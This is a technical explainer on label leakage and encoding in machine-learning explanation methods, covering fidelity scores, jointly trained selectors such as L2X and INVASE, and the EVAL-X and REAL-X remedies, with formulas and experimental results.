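# Label Leakage and Encoding in Explanations Trained on Fidelity Scores

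## How an explanation can score well by carrying the answer

Label leakage and encoding are two faults in explanations of machine-learning models' outputs. An explanation should show what in an input matters to the output, such as which words make a film review count as negative or which entries in a hospital record point to pneumonia. Researchers often grade explanations with a fidelity score, which measures how well a reader, either a person or another model, can work out the output from the explanation. An explainer trained to raise this score may learn to find the evidence, but it may also learn to give the reader the answer itself, in a code or in plain words, which raises the score too.

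### What an explainer produces

An explainer is the model or procedure that produces the explanation. Many explainers are selectors, which take an input made up of features (pixels, words, lab values) and return a mask, a string of zeros and ones in which each 1 marks a feature to keep. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) write the explanation as a pair consisting of the mask and the values of the features it keeps. For the input [a, b, c] and the mask [0, 1, 1], the explanation is the mask together with [b, c].

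An explanation has to include the mask with the values because a number means little unless the reader knows which feature it measures. A heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, while a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. Using the mask to identify features is harmless, but including it can also leak the answer, since the reader can learn from the mask itself.

Other explainers produce rationales, which are explanations in words. The words are either extracted from the input or written freely, as when a language model answers a question and adds a sentence explaining its answer.

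Explanations are graded by prediction mostly because there are no known correct explanations to compare them with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) notes that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate them. Expert judgment can be slow and expensive, and it is sometimes unavailable. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) mentions a neural network that predicts diabetes from an electrocardiogram, although clinicians do not yet know what in the trace is predictive. Human approval also doesn't measure whether the model used the features an explanation highlights. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, therefore separates plausible rationales, which people agree with, from faithful ones, which the model relied on.

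### The scores

The simplest fidelity score measures how often a model, called the predictor, predicts the label correctly from the kept features alone. The evaluator hides everything outside the mask and gives the predictor the rest.

Counting right answers ignores how sure the predictor was, so many papers use the log-likelihood instead. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, averaged over cases. The best possible score is 0, which means certainty in the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.1, a confident mistake, gives −2.30. Entropy, the matching measure of uncertainty, is the average log-likelihood, with the sign reversed, of a predictor that knows only the true odds. For a label that splits evenly between two values, the entropy is 0.69. The score −0.69 appears often in this literature because a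 predictor that has learned nothing from the explanation can do no better on such a label.

Two scores from DeYoung and colleagues measure how the original model's confidence changes. Here m(x) is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label on the full input x, and r is the rationale.

- Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r). A large drop suggests that the rationale mattered.
- Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r alone). A small drop suggests that the rationale was enough.

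*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) flips the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so it helps to check which version a paper reports. It illustrates comprehensiveness with a short, favourable film review. The model is 70% confident that the review is positive, and 40% confident after the explanatory words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3.

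Both formulas have a practical weakness. A photograph with most of its pixels blanked out looks unlike anything in the training data, and this unfamiliarity may cause more of the model's errors than the lost information does. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the accuracy of an ordinary model fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on the altered photographs still reached 63.53%.

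Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top fraction with the average colour, trains a model from scratch on the modified images, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall indicates a better ranking.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRESH, a method that keeps the part of the input that ROAR removes. One model scores the importance of each word, an extractor selects the top-scoring words, and a separate classifier sees only these extracts in both training and testing. On film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.94 using 30% of the text, against 0.95 for a model using all of it. The method guarantees that the classifier used nothing outside the extract. Jain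 and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show why the extractor chose that extract, which is the important question. Puli and colleagues later use the name "FRESH" for a test on the opposite part of the input, in which they delete the selected features, predict the label from the remainder, and count failure to predict it as success for the explanation.

Simulatability is the usual score for written explanations, and for human readers generally. It measures how well a simulator, which can be a person or another model, predicts a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the basic test, forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and must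 say what change to the input would change that output. In newer work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the simulator instead predicts the model's behaviour on an input that has already been altered.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that forward simulation is trivial with many methods because the explanation directly reveals the output. For example, LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one input with a simpler one, gives a predicted probability along with its explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study with human participants, withheld the AI's classification during its 20 test trials so that nobody could read off the answer.

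A simulator can also do well without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models only a task description, the class names and the case to classify. On several datasets, these simulators matched the task model more than 70% of the time. The task model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have matched it only 50% of the time. The simulators were guessing some of the task model's mistakes from the input alone.

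### Height and hair colour

Puli and colleagues illustrate encoding with an example in which a patient has either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. The explainer uses all the observable patient data, including labs, symptoms and vital signs, to determine which is more likely. It then selects the patient's height as the explanation if pneumonia is likely, and hair colour if not. Neither feature has any bearing on pneumonia, but a reader who knows this rule can predict the diagnosis from which feature was selected, as accurately as anyone could from the full record.

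Some invented numbers show how complete the transfer is. Suppose that half the patients have pneumonia and that the full record always puts the probability at either 90% or 10%. A reader with the full record gets an average log-likelihood of −0.33. A reader who sees "height, 178 cm" and takes it at face value learns nothing and gets −0.69. A reader who has picked up the habit gets −0.33, as good as the full record. All of the gain comes from the choice of feature, and the 178 contributes none of it. That is encoding: the fact that the explainer made a particular selection tells the reader more about the label than the selected values do. (The formal definition turns this into a statement about conditional dependence.)

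Whether this explainer scores well depends on which model is used to evaluate its explanations. A classifier trained on the explanations themselves, as in FRESH, can learn that height means pneumonia. The original diagnostic model never trained on such fragments and should not treat the mere presence of a height as a symptom, so the explainer should score poorly on a sufficiency test. It should also score poorly on ROAR, because the informative lab values remain in the record after the height is removed.

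An explainer can also pick features whose ordinary meaning happens to point to the answer, so a reader can recover the answer without being trained to decode the explanation.

### Where the signal can sit

An explainer can signal the label through *which* features it selects, as in this film review adapted from Puli and colleagues: "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The explainer uses the whole review to identify "not great" as the description of the film, then selects "terrible", which describes the day. Because "terrible" is more strongly associated with bad reviews than "not great" is, a predictor that sees only the selected word is more confident of the right label than it would be if it saw "not great". Hsia and colleagues describe a cruder version that, unlike this one, requires a reader who has learned the code, because the explainer outputs a period for every positive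 review and a comma for every negative one.

Position can carry the answer when the features are all alike. Puli and colleagues describe a hypothetical explainer for photographs of cats and dogs that keeps a single pixel, from the right half of the image for a dog and from the left half for a cat. The pixel can be plain background with an uninformative colour, because its location alone identifies the label. A small image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 possible locations, so one pixel can encode far more than two labels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) observed this in practice in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, where a trained selector encoded the identity of handwritten digits in the same way.

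A text explanation can reveal the answer in its ordinary wording, so it hardly needs a code. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A reader who has never seen the question can pick the right option from that sentence.

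An explanation can still carry the answer when the labels are hidden. Poché and colleagues tested a protocol that replaces class names with tags such as Class_0, so that simulators have to learn from the explanations what each tag stands for. They then added a method designed to reveal nothing about how the model works. Its whole explanation is the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon" next to Class_0, yet it beat every other method of its family in the comparison. They add that masking the class names in the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym would also reveal the class.

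### Two meanings of "label leakage"

Hase and colleagues use "label leakage" to mean that an explanation's text reveals the output to whoever reads it, as in the marathon example. Jethani and colleagues, in *Don't be fooled*, use the same phrase for a different problem, in which the explainer has access to the label when it chooses the features. Their example is a discharge summary containing the words "denies chest pain". Given the full summary, the patient's chance of readmission might be 55%. If the patient was in fact readmitted, an explainer with access to that label can leave out "denies", and the remaining words may suggest an 80% chance.

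Comparing the explanation with the full input shows the difference. The pneumonia explainer sees only the patient's record, so its explanation can predict the diagnosis as well as the whole record does but, on average, no better. Jethani and colleagues prove that when an explainer also sees the true label, the subset of features it chooses can predict the label better than all the features together. A subset that outperforms the full input is therefore a warning sign of label leakage, although a poorly fitted predictor can produce the same pattern. Puli and colleagues use "label leakage" only for explainers that see the observed label, and treat it as related to encoding but not yet covered by their definition.

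### Explaining the data or explaining the model

"Label" can mean either the truth about the patient or the output of a model, and Puli and colleagues complain that the literature often blends the two. An explanation of the data should pick out features that predict real outcomes in the population, while an explanation of a model should pick out features that predict the model's output, right or wrong. The mathematics is the same whether the labels come from the world or from the model, but the correct explanations can differ. If a model ignores a lab test that predicts the disease well, the test belongs in an explanation of the data but not in an explanation of the model.

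The scores differ in which model they test. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency query the original model, while ROAR trains a new one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new model is not the one that the importance estimates came from, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. They make a similar criticism of EVAL-X, which relies on a separate evaluator model and, in their view, has more to do with justifying the label than with explaining the model. An explainer can encode either the model's predicted label or the true label, so both kinds of score can be exploited.

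### Why predictability cannot settle the matter

Marking down every explanation from which a reader can recover the output would penalize good explanations. Suppose another explainer, given the same pneumonia patients, selects a fever and a shadow on the chest X-ray. The reader can recover the diagnosis because these findings are evidence for it, and the explanation could score exactly −0.33, the same as the height-and-hair code.

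Human explanations often carry the answer too. Hase and colleagues trained a language model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and estimated that human explanations reveal it about 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another. People often explain an answer partly by stating it, and Hase and colleagues say explicitly that leakage does not make an explanation bad.

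Telling evidence from signal therefore requires a second measurement. For a mask, one can measure what the kept values would predict if someone had picked those features without looking at the patient. Height would then predict nothing, while fever would still predict pneumonia. A gap between this prediction and the original one shows that the choice of features encodes the answer. Free text doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because the same words are both the explainer's choices and the explanation's content. Hase and colleagues instead split explanations into those that give the answer away and those that don't, and measure how much each group helps.

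## Selectors trained together with their own reader: rationales, L2X and INVASE

The height-and-hair-colour code works only on a reader who has learned it, and joint training produces such a reader automatically. Joint training optimizes the selector and predictor on one objective, so the predictor can learn any regularity in the selections, even if the selected features are unrelated to the label.

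Researchers had good reasons to train the selector and predictor together. Joint training requires no examples of correct explanations. It also trains the predictor on fragments of the input, so it can handle them in testing, whereas an ordinary image classifier does poorly when most of the pixels are missing.

### Rationales as a cooperative game

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, designed the text version that most later work builds on. Their selector reads a whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from these probabilities produces the mask z, and the predictor sees only the words that the mask keeps. Training minimizes the expected value of

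cost = ‖prediction − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The first term is the squared error between the predicted rating and the true rating y, which is the only supervision. The second term penalizes each word kept. The third penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, the better of their two selectors kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those lay in sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. The cost function doesn't guarantee these good results, because it doesn't require the kept words to mean anything as long as the predictor can turn them into the right rating.

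*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure called degeneration, in which the selection encodes the label in trivial information such as punctuation or position. For example, a selector could keep only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then get the label right every time from the word's position. The selection is as short as possible but explains nothing. In principle, any selector that can guess the label from the full text can degenerate in this way.

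To test whether this happens in practice, they ran Lei and colleagues' method on passages about a beer's appearance, replacing the rating with a positive or negative label. They penalized selections of more than three pieces or 20% of the words. The selector tended to keep colour words. In one positive review it kept "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these passages start with the colour, so a selector can use some colour words to mark positive reviews and others to mark negative ones. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that reads everything, which is consistent with a code that works best on the training data. This doesn't prove that the selector used a code, since some drinkers may prefer dark beer.

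Yes-or-no labels may make the problem worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that numerical ratings give the selector finer feedback, which would help explain why the original results looked so good.

### A third player for the leftover text

A degenerate selection leaves the real evidence behind, and Yu and colleagues' remedy exploits this. They add a third player, a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector did not keep. The selector then incurs an extra penalty of

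max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin. The penalty disappears once the leftover words predict the label worse than the kept words by at least h. Keeping a comma and leaving "pretty gross" behind therefore becomes expensive.

They also tried giving the selector an extra input, the label that a separate classifier predicted from the full text. This makes a code easier to construct, because the selector only has to pass on a label it already has. The table gives their results on full beer reviews when each method kept 10% of the words. Precision is the share of kept words that fell within the human annotations. A classifier reading the full text reached 87.59% accuracy.

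| Selector | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05% | 86.14% |
| The same, with third player | 83.45% | 86.54% |
| Given the predicted label | 87.10% | 68.37% |
| Given the predicted label, with third player | 86.16% | 85.67% |

Giving the selector the predicted label raised accuracy by five points but cut precision by almost eighteen points. Anyone choosing by fidelity score would have picked the worst explainer in the table. Adding the third player restored nearly all of the lost precision and lowered accuracy by about one point.

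Yu and colleagues prove that any selection rule satisfying three conditions is a global optimum of their objective. The selected words must predict the label as well as the full text does, the leftover words must predict it worse by the required margin, and the selection must be short and made of few pieces. But a rule can meet all three conditions and still encode the label. If the length limit leaves room, a selector can keep evidence such as "pretty gross" and also select a comma in every negative review. The third player encourages the selector to include the evidence but does much less to prevent it from adding a code.

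It also works poorly when the evidence is longer than the limit. On AskUbuntu, a task of matching similar technical questions, the label-informed selector with the third player kept 20% of the words. The remaining words ranked questions almost as well as the selected ones, with a mean average precision of 48.37 against 48.55.

Another remedy is to let the predictor learn from full texts. In the original setup it never sees a full text, so little stops it from overfitting to the fragments it receives. *FR* (2022), short for "folded rationalization", has the selector and the predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal representations. The encoder that processes the fragments is therefore also trained on full texts.

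In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as communication. An explainer receives a text and a classifier's output and sends a few words to a simulator, called the "layperson". Their score, the communication success rate, is a form of simulatability. They also train the explainer and layperson jointly, and take several precautions against what they call trivial protocols. The layperson is a simple linear model, because a more powerful one could do well even with bad explanations. It receives a bag of words, which has no word order, so the first-word, last-word code can't work. The explainer may not send stopwords (very common words such as "the"), and by the end of training it receives the classifier's output only 20% of the time. A further loss term trains it to reproduce the classifier's internal representation.

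These precautions block the simplest codes. They would probably not block the colour code, because "yellow" is not a stopword, a linear model can give it a weight, and an explainer can usually infer the label from the whole text.

### When the selector has already settled the answer

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes in trained systems by training a new classifier to predict the original system's decision from the mask alone, without the words. With masks from Lei and colleagues' method, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%.

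Masks from FRESH, which trains the selector and the classifier separately, gave 54.23% and 35.35%. So separate training leaked less than joint training on these two datasets, but it still leaked, and on a dataset of medical evidence it leaked more. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the test doesn't show that the predictor used the signal. Some of the signal could be harmless, for instance if the evidence for one class tends to come near the end of a text.

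A selector can also mislead without any unusual signal. Jacovi and Goldberg invent this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is, because people also write "not disappointed", and that the selector was trained on human highlights, where people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. Because it passes that word only after choosing a negative label, "disappointed" becomes as reliable a sign for the predictor as "Iran" was for the selector. A user sees an understandable mistake about "disappointed", even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

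The system is described as selecting and then predicting, but in effect it now predicts, selects and predicts again. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating the first prediction as the system's decision. In their scheme, predict-select-verify, the predictor classifies the full text, the selector finds words that support this decision, and the predictor confirms that it reaches the same decision from those words alone. The selector can no longer cause the decision, so there is nothing to gain from encoding a label in its selection. However, the check is a weak test of which words mattered. "Disappointed" would pass it easily, even if "Iran" had been the deciding word in the full review. The check does justify Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower claim that the highlighted words support the decision.

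### Correlations that exist only in the selections

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem can arise even in clean data, where features such as punctuation or colour don't correlate with the label. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that every review contains both periods and commas. The probability that a review is positive given that it contains a period is then just the overall probability, 50%. But if the selector keeps a period from each positive review and a comma from each negative one, a selected period always indicates a positive review. The predictor learns from these filtered samples, and filtering can create a dependence between two variables that are independent in the full data. In a real but admittedly cherry-picked example from the paper, the trained selector's entire rationale for a positive rating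 of a beer's appearance was a period.

In one experiment, the selector's objective did not include accuracy, so it kept an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, and much of it is probably memorization, since this selector had no incentive to signal anything. But the experiment does show that the predictor will fit almost any pattern, so a pattern that starts by accident can grow once the selector is also rewarded for accuracy.

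Their fix is an attacker, a second selector trained to make the same predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can fool it just by selecting a period in a negative one. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 answer on whatever the attacker selects. Genuine evidence is harder to attack, because negative reviews contain fewer positive phrases.

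Liu and colleagues consider a phrase that appears in a share a of positive reviews and a share b of negative ones. If selector and attacker both pick it whenever they can, the predictor's confidence that it means "positive" settles at (a + b/2)/(a + b). They use this to show that real evidence keeps a confidence of at least 0.75 as long as it is no rarer in positive reviews than in negative ones. But the formula depends only on how often a phrase appears, not on its meaning, so a period that appears in every review also gets 0.75. A phrase ten times rarer in negative reviews than in positive ones gets about 0.95. By this calculation, the attacker is useful because it makes a code less rewarding for the selector than good evidence, though the code still earns some reward.

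The fix helped. Attacks succeeded at a very high rate on the ordinary predictor and about half the time on the corrected one, as random answers would. The rationales agreed better with human annotations in all nine beer-review settings, by up to nine points of F1. Hotel reviews about service show most clearly how little accuracy reveals about the rationales. The original method was 97.5% accurate, but its rationales scored an F1 of 33.5 against the human ones. With the attacker, accuracy was 97.0% and F1 was 47.1. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller differences should be treated with some caution.

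### L2X and INVASE

The same game works for any kind of input. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which trains a selector to pick the k features that are most informative about a model's output. Their target is the mutual information between the selected features and the output, meaning how much knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of selected features vary from case to case. Jethani and colleagues, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write both methods as versions of one objective:

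maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

The average E runs over inputs x with their labels y, and over masks s drawn from the selector's probabilities for each x. The function m hides every feature outside the mask, and q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of features selected, and λ sets its weight. INVASE uses this penalty to limit the selection, while L2X fixes the number of features, k, in advance. INVASE also trains a third network, a baseline, and subtracts its log-likelihood on the full input. This stabilizes training without changing which selector is best.

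The derivation of L2X shows how the code arises. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so Chen and colleagues maximize a lower bound on it. The bound uses a separate reader for every possible set of k features, and each reader predicts the output from the values in its own set. In practice, one network replaces all these readers. It receives the input with zeros in place of the unselected features, and the positions of the zeros usually identify the selected set.

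Under joint training, the separate reader for pixel 300 is trained only on the images for which the selector chose that pixel. If the selector chooses it only for sevens, the reader's best prediction is "seven", whatever the pixel's brightness. Separate readers would be harmless if each were trained on all the inputs, because the reader for pixel 300 would then learn only the little that the pixel's brightness reveals about the digit.

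Such an arrangement can arise in training without anyone designing it. Early on, the selector may happen to select pixel 300 slightly more often for sevens than for other digits. The predictor then learns to raise the probability of "seven" when it receives that pixel, which makes the pixel a better choice for sevens. Each update shifts the selector further in the same direction, until it consistently selects pixel 300 for sevens.

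The penalty on selected features, meant to keep explanations readable, favours a code over real evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 pixels of pen stroke and a one-pixel code both give a log-likelihood of −0.05, and that the penalty is 0.01 per pixel. The stroke scores −0.05 − 0.40 = −0.45, and the code scores −0.05 − 0.01 = −0.06.

### One feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1. Suppose the input has D features and the label has K possible values. If the label is a deterministic function of the input, K is at most D, and the penalty R increases with each additional selected feature, then the optimum of the joint objective selects at most one feature.

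The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector infers the class from the whole input and selects the matching feature. The predictor then gives that class a probability of 1, whatever the feature's value. This yields a log-likelihood of 0, the maximum, with only one feature selected per case. A solution that selects more features can't improve on 0 and incurs a larger penalty, so it scores lower.

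The lemma assumes that m marks hidden features with a token that never occurs as a value, so the predictor can always tell a selected feature from a hidden one. L2X marks hidden features with zero, so a selected feature whose value is zero looks hidden. This makes the code slightly smaller, because the selector can signal only with nonzero features.

Even a mask that keeps a single pixel can encode many messages. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a one-pixel mask can encode up to 784 different messages, and ten are enough to identify the digit. When the label is uncertain, the selector can use the extra masks to encode sets of probabilities, such as "70% a four, 30% a nine", with 78 sets available for each digit. With two pixels, the number of possible masks rises to 306,936. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that the selector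 needs only enough features for the number of available masks to match the number of different probability forecasts it has to convey.

They then trained L2X on MNIST with selection limits ranging from 1 to 200 pixels, and chose the smallest limit that kept accuracy within five points of the 97.8% scored by a model that sees the whole image. That limit was one pixel, from which L2X's predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. An evaluator trained independently of the selector did barely better than chance on the same pixels.

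INVASE reached 93.1% and failed differently. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization with so many features. A third jointly trained selector, which they built for comparison, encoded some ones and sevens by selecting a few pixels or none.

Lemma 1 describes the optimum, which training doesn't always reach, and Chen and colleagues' own tests of L2X were more encouraging. On images of threes and eights, L2X kept 4 of 49 square patches, and the original classifier, seeing only those, gave the same answer as before 95.8% of the time. On film reviews, people who read ten selected words agreed with the model's verdict in 84.4% of cases. Neither the classifier nor the human readers had trained with the selector, so they couldn't have learned a private code. L2X evidently can find real evidence when it is allowed to select enough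 of the input. But its objective doesn't reward real evidence over a code, and a user who lowers the limit to get a neater explanation makes a code more likely. A selector that shows "disappointed" and hides "Iran" would also score well with human readers.

### The feature that decides which features matter

Jethani and colleagues identify a second failure, which involves control-flow features. These are inputs that determine which other inputs the label depends on. In their example, a model predicts the risk of death for a patient with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the heart may be damaged, and cardiac imaging shows how badly. If troponin is normal, the pain may come from somewhere else, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin therefore matters for every patient, because it determines which test to look at.

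A jointly trained selector can use the troponin value to choose other features and leave troponin itself out of the explanation. It selects the cardiac imaging for one group of patients and the chest X-ray for the other. The predictor can tell the patient's group from which test was selected, so including troponin would add to the selection penalty without improving accuracy. A doctor who reads these explanations would never learn that the model depends on troponin. Unlike the single pixel, the selected features are genuine evidence, so a reader could easily mistake the explanation for a complete one.

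Lemma 2 states the general result for labels that follow a decision tree, in which some features choose the branch and others determine the label at its end. If each branch ends in a different set of features, the optimal selector omits every feature used only to choose the branch. The proof compares a selector that keeps all the features along the path with one that keeps only those at the end. Both selections determine the label's probabilities exactly, because each set of end features belongs to only one branch. The second selector scores better because it selects fewer features.

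To test this, Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets in which the sign of one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. A correct explanation would always include that feature. L2X selected it in 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of cases, and INVASE in 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%. The lemma predicts 0%. They attribute the nonzero rates to incomplete optimization in INVASE, and in L2X to a limit k that sometimes left room for an extra feature.

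Chen and colleagues tested L2X in 2018 on similar data, with a switch feature and two groups of four features, and it beat every other method they tested. They scored each method by the median rank it gave the five relevant features in each case. A method that ranks the four ordinary features first and the switch last has a median rank of 3, the same as a perfect ranking.

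## EVAL-X: scoring a selection with a model trained on random subsets

A predictor trained alongside a selector can't be used to detect whether the selector encodes the label in its choice of features, because the predictor's accuracy may depend on that encoding. Jethani and colleagues propose passing the selections to a second model, EVAL-X, which is trained separately from the selector and predicts the label from the same pixels or words. If EVAL-X is much less accurate than the original predictor, the original predictor was probably relying on which features were selected rather than on their values.

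### Training on coin flips

For each training example, the procedure flips a fair coin for every feature. Heads keeps the feature, and tails replaces it with a token that marks it as hidden. The network predicts the label from whatever remains, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise the probability it gives to the correct label. When the same example comes up again, new coin flips hide a different half of it. In symbols, training looks for the θ that will

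maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, r); θ) ], where each r_i is 1 with probability 0.5

Here r is the random mask. This is the objective that L2X and INVASE use, except that it has no penalty on selected features and the mask is drawn at random instead of chosen by a selector.

The method depends on the coin flips being independent of the image. During training, pixel 300, which the earlier selector kept only for sevens, appears in about half of the images of every digit. Its presence is therefore unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X can learn only from the pixel's brightness.

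Suppose a selector keeps a set of features v with values a. A model trained on the selector's masks learns the probability of the label given that the features in v have the values a and that the selector chose v. EVAL-X trains on coin-flip masks, which are independent of the input and the label, so it learns the probability of the label given the values alone. It therefore estimates what the selected values would predict if someone had picked those features without looking at the case.

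ROAR and FRESH don't have this protection. Both train a new model on inputs that the explainer has already altered, so the model can learn to predict the label from which features the explainer kept or removed. EVAL-X's random subsets also make the model familiar with partial inputs, but the choice of features in them gives no information about the label.

An explainer's score is how often EVAL-X predicts the right label from test data masked by that explainer. Jethani and colleagues also report AUROC. With two labels, this is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Puli and colleagues instead use a log-likelihood version of the score. The height-and-hair-colour explainer does no better than chance on any of these scores.

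The theory assumes that EVAL-X has learned the right probabilities for every subset of features, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 2^784 possible masks. EVAL-X trains on only a tiny fraction of them and has to generalize to the rest. The training masks are also similar in size. Random sampling keeps each pixel with probability 1/2, so a mask keeps 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and practically every mask keeps between 340 and 440. A single-pixel mask is possible but will never come up in practice.

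Jethani and colleagues present EVAL-X as a way to avoid querying a model on unfamiliar inputs, and it achieves this for selections of about half the features. It has to extrapolate for very short selections, which are the ones most likely to hide a code. Randomly drawing the number of features to keep, and then the features themselves, would train the network on small masks without making the masks depend on the input. Puli and colleagues mention that the same probabilities can also be estimated with generative models that fill in the hidden features.

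### REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues also use this kind of model to train a selector, which they call REAL-X. It has two objectives:

selector: maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, s); θ) − λ‖s‖₀ ] over β, where each s_i is 1 with probability f_β(x)_i

predictor: maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, r); θ) ] over θ, where each r_i is 1 with probability 0.5

Here β stands for the selector's parameters, and f_β(x)_i is the probability that the selector keeps feature i of input x. The term ‖s‖₀ counts the selected features, and λ is the penalty for each one. The selector's objective, on the first line, is the same as in joint training. Joint training would also adjust θ on that line, but REAL-X adjusts θ only on the second, where the selector's masks s don't appear. The selector still adapts to the predictor, but its masks can't influence how the predictor is trained.

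Each training step draws a batch of examples, flips coins to choose which features the predictor sees, and updates the predictor. It then draws masks from the selector and updates the selector according to how well the predictor did with them. Training the predictor to completion first and the selector afterwards works about as well. Because a mask consists of zeros and ones, it doesn't change smoothly with the selector's probabilities, so ordinary gradients are unavailable. REAL-X instead uses the REBAR gradient estimator, which reduces the noise of random draws with a smoothed version of the mask.

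This breaks the feedback loop that produces the pixel-300 code. If the selector by chance picks the pixel slightly more often for sevens, the predictor doesn't learn to treat that selection as a sign of a seven. Continuing the pattern therefore doesn't improve the selector's score, and the penalty of λ per selected pixel discourages it.

It would take less work to train many selectors jointly, with different settings, and keep the one that EVAL-X scores highest. But Jethani and colleagues point out that when a code is the best solution to the joint objective, this approach can find a good selector only among those whose training went badly.

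### Digits

For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which trains its selector and predictor jointly but otherwise uses REAL-X's optimization method and penalty. A difference between BASE-X and REAL-X therefore points to the coin-flip predictor as the cause. The researchers tuned every method, on both the digits and the two-label X-ray task, by the same five-point rule that left L2X with a single pixel. The table compares the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selections.

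| Selector | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

L2X has the best score in the first column, and each of its explanations is a single pixel. EVAL-X identifies 11.4% of the digits from those pixels. A model that always answered "one" would score the same, because 1,135 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are ones. EVAL-X never trained on masks this small, but the result is believable because the value of one pixel gives very little information about which digit someone wrote.

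INVASE and BASE-X lose 43 and 36 points, so the pixels they select carry some evidence, but much less than the accuracy of their own predictors suggests. REAL-X loses only 7, and its selections look sensible, tracing the whole digit or the parts that distinguish it from others. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) later ran REAL-X on threes and eights only. REAL-X consistently marked the arcs on the left side, which are present in an eight and missing in a three, while INVASE's selections varied less from image to image.

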